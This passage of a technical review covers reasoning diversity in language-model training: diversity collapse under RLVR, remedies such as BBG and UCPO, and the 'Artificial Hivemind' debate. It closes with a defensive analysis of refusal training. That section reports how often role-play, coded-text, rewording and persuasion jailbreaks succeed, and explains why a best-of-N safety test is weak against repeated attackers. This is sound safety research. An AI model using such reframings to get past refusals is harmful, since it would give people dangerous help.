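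The team did not measure whether new routes caused the additional successes. They suggest counting the distinct routes among each model's attempts before and after reinforcement learning. They also propose giving both models the same number of mixed groups during training. If the diverse model's advantage then disappeared, the mixed groups had probably caused that advantage.

### Varied selection against random selection

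For someone choosing training data, random selection is a more realistic alternative to a diverse set than a deliberately similar one. From each of three published collections of solutions (OpenThoughts3, INTELLECT-3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2), Zhang and colleagues selected 100,000 solutions with their own method, 100,000 at random, and 100,000 with each of up to four other methods. They trained OLMo3-7B on each selection, then ran 64 steps of reinforcement learning.

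Their method had a higher average score than random selection on all three collections, at both pass@1 and pass@8. It also beat every other method they tried. The relative gains over random selection and the other methods ranged from 1.2% to 10.8%. For example, if random selection averaged 40%, gains in this range would add between 0.5 and 4.3 percentage points.

Each selection had only one training run, and pass@1 and pass@8 came from the same attempts, so the comparison with random selection gives three separate results, one per collection. If the two methods were equally good, a given method would do better on all three collections by chance one time in eight. The gains also varied between benchmarks, with some losses.

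The gap between diverse and similar selections was much larger. On the same three collections, average accuracy in mathematics was 4.9 to 18.5 points higher with the diverse selection after only 8 or 16 steps of reinforcement learning. The diverse selection did worse on a few other tests. With INTELLECT-3, for example, the diverse model solved 1.75% of Enigmata puzzles within four attempts, while the similar model solved 6.00%.

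Choosing the most spread-out solutions did worse than the team's method on OpenThoughts3, perhaps because it selected too many unusual ones. This alternative used the same fingerprints but always added the solution farthest from those already chosen, without first dividing the collection into groups.

The method does need much less computation than the alternatives based on embeddings or on the model's gradients. It processed about 2.1 million solutions in roughly three hours on one computer, while the alternatives needed between 64 and 232 hours of graphics-processor time on collections of about that size. So even a small gain could be worthwhile for a developer who already has a large pool of solutions.

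### Sixteen approaches to each problem

RRV and colleagues created varied solutions instead of selecting them from an existing pool. They took 64 problem-solving heuristics from the mathematician George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, including working backwards, drawing a figure and solving a simpler, similar problem first. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 128 solutions for each pair of a GSM8K problem and a heuristic. The team discarded solutions with wrong answers, and a reward model chose the remaining one that best followed the heuristic.

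The same Llama model then trained on these solutions, with 1 to 64 heuristics per problem, before reinforcement learning on harder mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. The STaR model trained on its own correct reasoning, without instructions to vary the approach.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Pass@1 before | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
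|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.1% | 46.3% | 44.2% |
| STaR | 13.0% | 46.3% | 45.7% |
| 2 heuristics | 10.2% | 47.4% | 43.0% |
| 4 heuristics | 10.4% | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| 8 heuristics | 10.8% | 46.8% | 44.1% |
| 16 heuristics | 11.3% | 47.7% | 48.1% |
| 32 heuristics | 11.5% | 48.0% | 45.2% |
| 64 heuristics | 11.5% | 48.2% | 47.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, STaR had the best pass@1, which even 64 heuristics did not match. The varied solutions were better only at pass@64. After reinforcement learning, the model with 16 heuristics led the model with no preparation by 3.9 points at pass@64, and its pass@1 was 18.4%, compared with 16.9%. Reinforcement learning lowered the unprepared model's pass@64 by about two points, and much of the lead at pass@64 came from avoiding that loss.

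The benefit did not grow steadily with the number of heuristics. With 2, 4 or 8, pass@64 after reinforcement learning was slightly lower than with no preparation, and 32 did worse than either 16 or 64. The team suggests that 16 worked best because reinforcement learning used groups of 16 attempts, enough for each group to include most of the approaches. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with groups of eight, and eight heuristics worked best on three of four benchmarks, which gives this explanation some support. But it does not explain why 64 heuristics did better than 32 with Llama, and some of the pattern could be due to differences between training runs.

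The amount of data also increased with the number of heuristics. The team fixed the number of training steps but used more solutions in each step, so a model trained on 16 heuristics saw 16 times as many solutions as a model trained on one. To control for this, the team ran a separate experiment with 7,408 solutions in each training set. One set had one solution to each of 7,408 problems, and the other had 16 approaches to each of 463 problems. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on the second set did better at every k, with an average relative gain of about 7%.

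Ju and colleagues gained less than RRV and colleagues, under two points at pass@16, when they replaced new problems with extra random solutions. One reason may be that GSM8K's grade-school problems are so alike that a model learns little more from 7,408 of them than from 463. Another is that RRV and colleagues also changed how they produced the solutions. They generated the 16 approaches with special prompts and used a reward model to choose among many candidates, while the single solutions were ordinary correct attempts. Training on 7,408 problems, each with one solution produced by a different heuristic, would separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of having several solutions.

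Many of the 16 approaches may not be mathematically different. The paper illustrates them with a problem about someone who sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and nearly all the example solutions divide 48 by 2 and add 24 to 48. One approach is to use an optimistic tone, and another is to quote a proverb. The gain may therefore come partly from varied habits, such as restating the problem or checking the answer, and partly from varied wording.

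The solutions helped only if their answers were correct. When the team trained models on solutions that followed the heuristics but reached wrong answers, adding more approaches made the results worse. After reinforcement learning, these models did worse than the unprepared model on all six benchmarks. Wrong solutions did no harm in the 50-example experiment by Du and colleagues, perhaps because it involved much less training.

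### How one update changes the probabilities

During reinforcement learning, a model can learn from a group with mixed results, but how much it changes also depends on its existing probabilities. RRV and colleagues calculate this dependence for a single token.

Let πⱼ be the probability of token j. Suppose the model draws token y in an attempt with advantage A, and let η be the size of the training step. The update raises the raw score of y by ηA(1 − π_y) and lowers the score of every other token by ηAπⱼ. To find the effect on the probability of y, one multiplies each change in score by the rate at which π_y responds to it. That rate is π_y(1 − π_y) for its own score and −π_yπⱼ for the score of another token. Adding up the products gives

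change in π_y ≈ ηA · π_y · [(1 − π_y)² + Σ πⱼ²]

where the sum covers all tokens except y.

Suppose ηA is 0.1. If y has a probability of 0.99 and one other token has the remaining 0.01, the change is

0.1 × 0.99 × (0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.00002

If y is instead one of four tokens with a probability of 0.25 each, it is

0.1 × 0.25 × (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) = 0.019

A successful attempt raises the probability of one of four equally likely tokens from 25% to about 26.9%. This increase is about 950 times as large as the increase for a token that was already almost certain.

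A failed attempt has the opposite effect. If ηA is −0.1 and the sampled token was one of four equally likely options, its probability falls by 0.019 and the other three gain about 0.006 each. If those tokens begin different approaches, failure with one makes the others more likely. If the model gives one approach a probability of 99%, a failure with it shifts almost no probability to the alternative.

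A confident model can still learn another approach if it tries it. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a success with the rarer token raises that token's probability by about 0.002, which is about 100 times the increase the common token gets from its own success. But the rarer token has only about a 15% chance of appearing at least once in a group of 16 attempts.

Spreading probability over more options also slows learning. With 16 equally likely tokens, a success raises the chosen token's probability by only 0.006. RRV and colleagues think this helps protect the model from settling on one approach too soon, but it could also delay learning when one approach really is best. The calculation assumes each token's score can be adjusted separately, but a real update changes weights that affect many tokens and problems at once. It also describes only a single step and does not predict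 how well a model will do after thousands of steps.

The team also conjectures that such updates teach a model to combine approaches within one solution. They used GPT-4o-mini to identify the heuristics in one solution to each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. For the model trained with 16 heuristics, the number of solutions using more than one rose from 7 before reinforcement learning to 17 after it. This result doesn't show that updates to single tokens caused the increase. If reinforcement learning made the solutions longer, for example, GPT-4o-mini would have had more text in which to find several heuristics.

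Combining approaches also does not guarantee a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model restates a problem about colouring an octagon, splits it into parts and considers a simpler case, but still gets it wrong. It counts only colourings with exactly four blue corners, although a colouring with a single blue corner also meets the condition.

### Harder problems, new tasks and other domains

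A model can generalise to harder versions of a familiar problem without being able to handle a new kind of task, so Zhang and colleagues tested difficulty separately. They trained on RLVE puzzles at levels 1 to 5, continued reinforcement learning up to level 10, and tested up to level 15. In one pair of Qwen3-4B models, the model trained on diverse solutions had higher coverage than the one trained on similar solutions at all 15 levels. The difference was 3.4 to 10.4 points, using pass@32 up to level 10 and pass@64 above it. Since levels 11 to 15 were harder than anything in training, this is good evidence of generalisation to harder problems. The comparison did not include randomly selected solutions, so any advantage over random selection is unknown.

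Most of the evidence on new kinds of task comes from experiments that varied the number of teachers. In the comparison with Qwen3-14B as the single teacher, fine-tuning used RLVE and reinforcement learning used twelve kinds of Enigmata puzzle. The model with twelve teachers also did better than the one-teacher model on other kinds of Enigmata puzzle. Another series tested models on problems that combine several skills, taken from OMEGA, a mathematics benchmark that neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning had used. Models with two to five teachers beat the one-teacher model in all 32 comparisons. These tests are more demanding than the one with 321 environments, but it is harder to attribute the gains to varied routes because the teachers changed too.

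RRV and colleagues tested their models on programming and on questions about long stories. For programming, they applied reinforcement learning on programming problems to the models trained with 32 or 64 heuristics. These models scored 52.3% and 52.8% on HumanEval, compared with 51.1% for a model that had only the reinforcement learning. The gain is small, and programming was new only relative to the earlier mathematics training, since the reinforcement learning also used programming problems.

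The story questions came from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over long narratives, and the models took this test after training only on mathematics.

| MuSR task | Original model | Reinforcement learning only | 32 heuristics first | 64 heuristics first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder mysteries | 50.5% | 53.2% | 56.9% | 57.4% |
| Object placements | 45.3% | 46.2% | 47.1% | 46.0% |
| Team allocations | 25.7% | 23.5% | 39.1% | 38.6% |

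Each question on team allocations has three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. The models without varied training scored below that, perhaps because they often failed to give a usable answer. If so, part of the large improvement from varied training could come from following the required format. RRV and colleagues compared the models with varied training only with ones that had no mathematics training before reinforcement learning. Including a STaR model, or one trained on the same number of ordinary solutions, would show how much of the benefit came from the varied approaches.

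## Why does reinforcement learning make solutions more alike, and what prevents it?

In the experiment by RRV and colleagues, varied preparation helped partly by preventing a fall in pass@64 during reinforcement learning. A fall in pass@64 while pass@1 rises is the usual sign of diversity collapse. This collapse happens because the reward is the same whether a model can find one correct route or ten, and because the model learns from its own attempts, most of which follow its usual routes.

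### How a small lead grows

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses both causes. RLVR maximises the total probability of correct solutions, so on the coin problem a model gets the maximum reward whether it always subtracts, always counts cases, or does each half the time.

Suppose a model solves a problem by counting cases in 30% of its attempts, solves it by subtraction in 20% and fails in the other half. Counting cases then accounts for 60% of its correct solutions and subtraction for 40%. A typical group of ten attempts contains three solutions by counting cases, two by subtraction and five failures. Under GRPO, each correct attempt has an advantage of 1 and each failure an advantage of −1.

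For simplicity, we treat each kind of attempt as a single token with its own raw score. For each attempt, the group's update adds ηA to the score for that kind, where η is the step size and A is the advantage. The smaller changes to the other scores cancel because the advantages add up to zero. If η is 0.1, the score rises by 0.3 for the case count and 0.2 for the subtraction, and falls by 0.5 for failure. The table continues the calculation, assuming that every group matches the current probabilities exactly.

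| Updates | Case count | Subtraction | Failure | Case counts among correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| 1 | 42.5% | 25.6% | 31.8% | 62.4% |
| 2 | 52.9% | 28.5% | 18.6% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 28.8% | 11.1% | 67.7% |

Both routes become more common, but the case count gains faster because more attempts use it. Lochab and colleagues show that the logarithm of the ratio between two correct routes grows by an average of

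ηA⁺K(π₁ − π₂)

per update. A⁺ is the advantage of a correct attempt, K is the number of attempts in a group, and π₁ and π₂ are the probabilities of the two routes. A wider gap therefore makes the next change larger. In GRPO, however, A⁺ shrinks as the model succeeds more often, from 1 at a success rate of 50% to 0.33 at 90%. On any one problem the drift slows as failures become rare, though nothing in the reward reverses it.

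Reinforcement learning can make a model's solutions more alike even if the model starts with no preference among them. Lochab and colleagues simulated GRPO with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When one correct output started with 57% of the probability assigned to correct outputs, it came to dominate in all five runs. When the three started equal, one still came to dominate every time, but which one varied. Chance differences in the early groups of sampled outputs were enough to give one an advantage.

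A rare route is also hard to recover, because a route with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about 0.8% of groups of eight. An unsampled route can still gain probability, although Lochab and colleagues say it can only lose it. In the first update above, failures lose so much probability that an unsampled third route would grow by about 5%, for example from 0.1% to 0.105%, though its share of the correct solutions would still fall.

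None of this lowers pass@k on the coin problem, because pass@k depends only on the total probability of success, which rises throughout the table. Collapse reduces coverage only if the model's habit of using one route carries over to problems that need the neglected one. For example, a model that has learned always to count cases will struggle with a problem that has forty tosses. The simulation has a single problem, so it can't test whether the habit carries over.

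### Training past the point of benefit

In a real model, coverage can keep falling long after single attempts have stopped improving. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through a set of about 7,500 competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The table shows the model's average score across two harder tests, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath.

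| Stage of training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| After 5 epochs | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| After 20 epochs | 37.7% | 70.6% |

The first five epochs raised pass@1 by nearly 11 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.5 points. The next fifteen raised pass@1 by 0.4 points and lowered pass@256 by another 4.6. Over those fifteen epochs, the success rate on the training problems rose from 68.7% to 77.1%, so the model became more reliable on those problems while barely improving on new ones. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining.

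Their explanation starts from the formula pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. Its derivative with respect to p gives the marginal value of a small increase in the success rate:

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹

For k = 1 this equals 1 whatever p is, so a given increase in p is equally valuable for pass@1 on any problem. For k = 256, nearly all the value comes from increasing p on problems that the model hardly ever solves.

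| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Pass@256 | Marginal value for pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 256 |
| 0.1% | 22.6% | 198 |
| 1% | 92.4% | 20 |
| 5% | 99.9998% | 0.0005 |
| 12.5% | over 99.9999% | 0.0000000000004 |

The last row corresponds to one success in eight attempts. If that were the true success rate, the chance of failing 256 times in a row would be (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 1.4 in a million billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that most updates in ordinary RLVR can't improve pass@256, because most are on problems the model has solved at least once in its eight attempts. By the end of training, 64% of the training weight fell on problems the model had solved in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16% at the start.

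However, eight attempts give a poor estimate of p. A problem with a true success rate of 5% is almost certain to be solved at least once in 256 attempts, but all of the first eight fail 66% of the time. The apparently unsolved problems therefore include many that the model can already solve. A single success can also be luck on a problem whose p is much lower than 12.5%. When Chen and colleagues allow for this uncertainty, the expected marginal value is 8.73 after no successes in eight attempts and 0.27 after one. The second figure is small, but far from the value in the table.

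The formula explains why further work on a solved problem adds so little coverage, but not why coverage falls, because it treats each problem separately. Coverage can fall only if training on solved problems makes the model worse at others.

Chen and colleagues tested this by training separate copies of the model, each only on problems with zero, one, four or eight successes in the current group of attempts. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the original model's on both of the harder tests they report. Training on problems with more successes led to progressively larger declines. This supports the idea that training on solved problems lowers pass@256, though each condition had only one training run.

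### Does reinforcement learning add any ability?

The fall in pass@k at large k is central to a dispute about what RLVR teaches. Chen and colleagues write that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, take this fall as evidence that RLVR adds no reasoning ability beyond that of the base model (the model before reinforcement learning). If the base model solves more problems when both models get enough attempts, RLVR has only made it quicker to find solutions that the base model could already write.

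Chen and colleagues reply that a model can learn to solve new problems even when the total number it solves falls. Across OlympiadBench, MinervaMath and the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the base model failed 265 problems in all 256 attempts and solved 711 at least once. After two epochs of training, the model solved 70 of the 265. By epoch 20, it solved 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711, a net loss of 114 problems.

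The team's own analysis shows that many of the 38 gains could be luck. If training doesn't change a problem's true success rate, and the model solves it only once in 512 attempts (256 before training and 256 after), that success will come after training half the time. Five successes would all come after training about 3% of the time. Only 3 of the 38 gains had five or more successes, and a few such results could turn up by chance among so many problems. Of the 152 losses, 32 were on problems that the base model had solved at least five times, so the evidence for real losses is much stronger than for real gains. It would be useful to draw another 256 attempts from the base model and count how many of the 265 problems it solves the second time.

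The experiment that trained only on problems with no successes is better evidence that RLVR can increase coverage. But the model had no correct solutions to learn from, so training could only make its wrong attempts less likely. This moves probability to everything else it might write, including correct solutions that were already possible but very rare. The higher pass@256 could therefore come from uncovering existing ability, which is compatible with the reading that Chen and colleagues dispute.

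Part of the disagreement is about what counts as ability. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 28% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it may still be able to solve a problem with no recorded success. The range of k also matters. Yue and colleagues reported a decline on AIME at k = 1,024, while most of the curves from Chen and colleagues stop at 256. A more direct test than comparing pass@k would be to sort the newly successful solutions by method and search for those methods in a much larger sample from the base model.

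The scoring rule also affects the comparison. Chen and colleagues accepted a solution if any boxed expression in it matched the right answer, which raised the base model's scores on every test. A stricter rule would mark some correct solutions wrong, and reinforcement learning would then seem to add ability where it had only taught the model to present its answer properly.

### Directing updates to unsolved problems

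Chen and colleagues built a remedy from the marginal value, called Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). Since p is unknown, the method begins by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then updates on the m successes among n attempts and averages k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ over the remaining uncertainty. For a problem with no successes, the average works out as

k(n + 1) / (n + k)

With n = 8 and k = 16, the setting the team used, the weight for a problem with no successes is 16 × 9/24 = 6. The weight falls to 2.09 for one success, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three, and the method drops problems with four or more successes from the update. GRPO gives every attempt an advantage of zero when all of them fail, so BBG instead penalises each failure directly. It also gives each success only 30% of the usual weight.

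That lower weight on successes comes from an existing method, W-RF, so W-RF is the natural comparison. The table also includes two simpler remedies: stopping W-RF after five epochs, and leaving out problems with at least six successes in eight.

| Training | OlympiadBench, pass@1 | OlympiadBench, pass@256 | MinervaMath, pass@1 | MinervaMath, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% | 24.4% | 80.9% |
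| W-RF, 20 epochs | 38.5% | 73.7% | 38.9% | 77.9% |
| W-RF, 5 epochs | 36.3% | 77.4% | 36.0% | 79.4% |
| W-RF without mostly solved problems | 37.9% | 77.2% | 35.0% | 80.8% |
| BBG | 37.1% | 78.5% | 37.1% | 81.1% |

BBG kept most of the gain at pass@1 and avoided the loss at pass@256. It did not clearly improve on the base model's coverage on these two tests. On AIME 2025, its pass@256 was 63.3%, against 53.3% for the base model, a difference of only three problems. Stopping early came within about two points of BBG on every measure in the table, with a quarter of the training. Each method was run only once, so gaps of about a point may not be reliable.

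These tests offer some evidence about unfamiliar problems, because the model was trained on school competition mathematics, while MinervaMath includes undergraduate physics and other sciences. BBG had better coverage than W-RF on these tests, but its single attempts were slightly worse. Chen and colleagues did not test altered problems or other changes of condition, so the results provide little evidence about robustness.

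### Spreading probability over correct solutions

BBG chooses which problems to train on but doesn't distinguish between correct solutions to the same problem. Lochab and colleagues do the opposite. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), aims to

maximise log Z − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

Z is the total probability of correct solutions, q is how that probability is divided among them, and u is an even division. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(u ‖ q), measures how far q is from even. For two correct solutions, it is 0 at 50/50, 0.02 at 60/40 and 1.61 at 99/1. The setting τ controls how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, and the team used 0.2. They prove that the best possible model under this objective is always right and gives every correct solution the same probability.

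In practice, UCPO takes the total advantage that GRPO would give the correct attempts and moves some of it towards the less probable ones. If there are n correct attempts, it multiplies the advantage of attempt i by

(1 − τ) + τn · vᵢ / Σvⱼ

where vᵢ is 1 divided by the attempt's probability, and the sum covers all the correct attempts. In the coin example, with three case counts and two subtractions, the advantage becomes 0.967 for each case count and 1.05 for each subtraction. The totals are 2.9 and 2.1, instead of 3 and 2. After one update, case counts would be 61.9% of correct solutions rather than 62.4%. At this setting the correction slows the drift in the example without stopping it. With τ = 1, both routes would get a total of 2.5.

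The example treats each route as a single output, but a language model assigns a probability to a complete text. A low probability can mean an unusual method, unusual wording or a long solution, since every extra token lowers the probability. UCPO's weights therefore don't necessarily favour rare methods.

The team trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and compared UCPO with GRPO and several other remedies. Two of these reward entropy, one through a term in the objective and the other through a bonus to the advantages. Another rewards success by a set of k attempts instead of by each attempt alone. The table gives pass@1 and pass@64, averaged over five mathematics tests.

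| Method | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.8% / 74.8% | 47.4% / 79.7% | 34.1% / 68.4% |
| Entropy in the objective | 41.6% / 75.0% | 48.0% / 81.7% | 31.4% / 69.0% |
| Entropy bonus to advantages | 40.1% / 75.5% | 46.4% / 83.1% | 32.1% / 72.4% |
| Pass@k reward | 35.1% / 77.9% | 42.7% / 79.9% | 28.8% / 71.1% |
| UCPO | 39.7% / 78.3% | 47.6% / 83.3% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

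UCPO scored 3.5 to 4.8 points higher than GRPO at pass@64. At pass@1, it scored about the same as GRPO for the two larger models and two points lower for the smallest. UCPO beat the best alternative for each model by less than one point at pass@64, but no single alternative was close to it for all three models. The pass@k reward lowered pass@1 by about five to seven points.

Entropy bonuses reward variety in everything the model writes, so they also make wrong outputs more likely, as the simulation shows. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best of four settings improved average pass@64 over GRPO by only 0.2 points, and no setting helped on every test.

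Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of mathematical expressions in each correct solution that didn't appear in any other correct solution to the same problem. The average was 21.5% with UCPO and 18.2% with GRPO. This measure reflects the reasoning more closely than a word count does, but a change of notation could raise it too. Even if UCPO produces more methods, the extra coverage must come from raising the success rate on problems the model would otherwise miss.

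The argument that UCPO improves robustness rests on a theorem about the worst case, where a change in conditions blocks the correct solutions the model is most likely to use. Spreading probability evenly across all the correct solutions then keeps the most probability on those that still work. A model split 60/40 between two routes could be left with 40%, while an even split always leaves 50%. But if the change is equally likely to block either route, both models keep 50% on average. The theorem also doesn't cover a change that blocks every route at once, such as wording that the model misreads. The experiments used ordinary mathematics tests, so they show better coverage but don't test the robustness claim.

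### Rewarding rare strategies

A reward can also favour rare methods directly, as in *Rewarding the Rare* (January 2026). A simple version would use a judge to sort the correct attempts in each group by strategy, and would then divide each attempt's advantage by the number of attempts that share its strategy. In the coin example, the three case counts would get a third each and the two subtractions a half each, so each route would receive a total of 1. Three rewordings of the case count would still share one route's reward, which is the main reason to prefer this method to weights based on the probability of the text.

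The result depends on how accurately the solutions are sorted. Even the strong model that Lee and colleagues used made some errors, and a training run would need such judgements for every group. Errors in the verifier also do more harm. If the verifier accepted the flawed coin solution that multiplies 4 by 4 and subtracts 1, that solution would probably be the only one of its kind in the group, so it would receive a higher reward than any of the sound ones.

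Replay reuses successful attempts from earlier in training, so it can keep a rare approach in the training data after the model has almost stopped producing it. However, the stored attempts gradually become less typical of what the current model writes, and replay preserves only approaches that the model has already found.

Higher coverage alone does not show that any of these rewards improves robustness. A direct test would be to train models with and without the diversity reward until their pass@1 on familiar problems is equal, then compare their pass@1 on altered ones. The test would also check whether a model that can use several methods switches to another when its usual one stops working.

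### Preference training and open-ended text

Models also give similar responses to requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a metaphor. A verifier can't score these responses, so developers often use preference training, which relies on ratings from people or from a reward model trained on people's choices. Preference training could narrow the output in another way, because a reward model may score one of several equally good responses higher, and training then favours that response.

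In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found some evidence of such uneven scoring. They collected 25 human judgements for each of hundreds of responses and compared them with scores from reward models and language-model judges. The scores matched the human ratings less well when people considered the responses similar in quality or disagreed about them.

The paper is better known for its claim that language models have become a hivemind, repeating themselves and one another. Jiang and colleagues drew 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, then measured how similar the responses' embeddings were. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. Average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They also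 report that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the responses formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes much of this evidence, mainly because the baseline is randomly paired responses. These usually answer different requests, so they share neither a topic nor a format. A better comparison is between responses that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Such pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Responses with different ideas can therefore have similar embeddings, which is also why embedding distance is a poor way to compare solutions to one mathematics problem.

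With the better baseline, the effect is smaller but still present. Pairs of responses to the same request in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as these pairs with different ideas. The metaphors did not form two clusters, but they were still very repetitive. Of 2,150 responses from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2% used the river and 3.3% used weaving. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as one dominant metaphor with many rare ones, which is arguably more uniform on this request than two clusters would be.

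Neither study has a reliable human baseline. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, and people might choose it almost as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence doesn't establish a hivemind, but they don't claim that there isn't one.

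Schaeffer and colleagues also disagree with Jiang and colleagues about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, found that most of the similarity remained, and called for changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others. They tried new prompts instead, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. Among responses that a sorting model could group by idea, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% with the strongest prompts. However, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of responses that the sorting model couldn't group roughly doubled.

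The cause of the repetition is also unknown. Jiang and colleagues list pre-training data, alignment training, memorisation and contamination with text from other models as possible causes, and leave the question to future work. Comparing a model's responses to the same requests before and after preference training, with a human baseline, would show how much that training contributes.

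## Can varied reasoning make refusals hold against unfamiliar attacks?

A model can correctly refuse a request for different reasons. It might refuse to help plan a burglary because the wording resembles requests in its training data, or because it has worked out what the user wants and who could get hurt. If the user rewords the request, a model that relied on the wording may comply, but one that recognised the purpose should still refuse. Some researchers therefore train models to reason about a request, sometimes from several angles, before replying.

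Developers usually teach a model to refuse through refusal training, fine-tuning it to answer harmful requests with a direct refusal such as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". They mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. The standard metric is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a harmful answer. This rate is usually low for plain requests and much higher for jailbreaks, which disguise or reframe a request to get past the training. Developers also vary the harmful requests they train on, so that fewer attacks are unfamiliar.

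### The safest of 128 replies

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, asked whether unfamiliar attacks exceed what a refusal-trained model can handle. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1 base models on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 30,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. They then tested the models on plain harmful requests and on four types of attack not covered in training: role-play, coded text, rewording and persuasion. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a guard model (a language model trained to label content as safe or unsafe), to assess the replies.

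With greedy decoding, the 8-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 3.5% of the plain requests, but to between 45.5% and 92% of the attacks. Wang and colleagues then drew up to 128 replies to each attack at temperature 1 and counted the attack as successful only if none of the replies was safe. With 128 replies, attack success was on average 60% lower than with greedy decoding. They infer that the model has the knowledge it needs to refuse, but that refusal training doesn't reliably get the model to use it.

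Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, reached a similar conclusion in another way. They found that a reasoning model could be made to refuse effectively with ten training examples, too few to teach it much about harm.

However, the best-of-128 test is easy to pass. If a model gives a safe reply only 4.6% of the time, 64 attempts will include at least one safe reply 95% of the time. The guard model's errors also add up. If it misses 2% of harmful replies, it will label at least one of 128 harmful replies safe 92% of the time. A reply can also be safe because it is garbled or off topic, which is no evidence that the model recognised the harm.

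### Why best-of-N is a diagnosis and not a defence

Suppose each reply to an attack is safe with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Among 20 replies, at least one is almost certainly safe, since the chance that all 20 are harmful is 0.1²⁰. But there is also an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) that at least one is harmful, which is all an attacker who can ask 20 times needs. A model can therefore get an excellent score on a best-of-20 test and still usually fail against that attacker.

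Pass@k counts a model as successful if at least one of its k attempts succeeds, but safety under repeated attack requires every reply to be safe. If each reply is independently safe with probability p, the chance that all k are safe is pᵏ. For a 99% chance that all 20 replies are safe, p must be about 0.9995.

A developer could try to use best-of-N as a defence, generating several replies and showing the user only the safest. That would multiply the computation and depend on the judge's accuracy. Identifying the safest reply would also be harder than in the test by Wang and colleagues, because their guard model was given the original, undisguised request with each reply, while a deployed system would have only the disguised one. The test can show that the model is able to produce a safe reply, but training still has to make it do so routinely.

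### The distance between familiar and unfamiliar requests

Wang and colleagues explain the failure of refusal training with a bound from domain adaptation, the study of how well a model trained on one kind of data performs on another. In its informal version,

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d + λ

Here ε_test is the error on unfamiliar attacks and ε_train is the error on the kind of request in the training data. The distance d measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request internally, and λ is an error that no model of that type could avoid. If ε_train is 3%, d is 50% and λ is 2%, the bound is 55%. Reducing ε_train to zero would lower the bound only to 52%. A method that makes the model represent attacks more like plain harmful requests could lower the bound much further by reducing d.

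The team projected these representations, the models' internal activations, onto a two-dimensional plot. After refusal training, the plain harmful requests were well separated from ordinary ones, but the unfamiliar attacks overlapped with the ordinary requests. The researchers conclude that direct refusals are so easy to imitate that the model can learn them through a shortcut, such as reacting to telltale words.

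The effect of extra data fits this explanation. Training on 5,000 harmful requests instead of 800, along with more ordinary requests, made the 8-billion-parameter model safer on plain requests. But attack success with greedy decoding rose from 31.5% to 45.5% for role-play, from 50% to 58% for coded text and from 84% to 92% for persuasion. It fell only for rewording, from 66% to 50%.

The bound adds less evidence than the plots and test results, because the team did not calculate d or λ and an upper limit on the error doesn't imply that the error will be large.

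### Training on reasoning with guidelines

The team's remedy is called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. They first place a set of guidelines before each harmful request and ask GPT-4o to respond. Under these guidelines, GPT-4o must explore several angles and approaches in clear steps, reflect regularly on its reasoning, and score the safety of that reasoning from 0 to 1. Before replying, it must review the scores and refuse if they are low.

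A language model then checks whether the reasoning followed the guidelines, and a guard model checks whether the reply was a refusal. The method keeps only responses that pass both checks. It then removes the guidelines from the prompts and fine-tunes the target model to produce the reasoning and the refusal from the request alone, which is called context distillation. Users of the trained model don't see the reasoning. This method differs from training on several separate solutions to one problem because the varied angles all occur within a single response.

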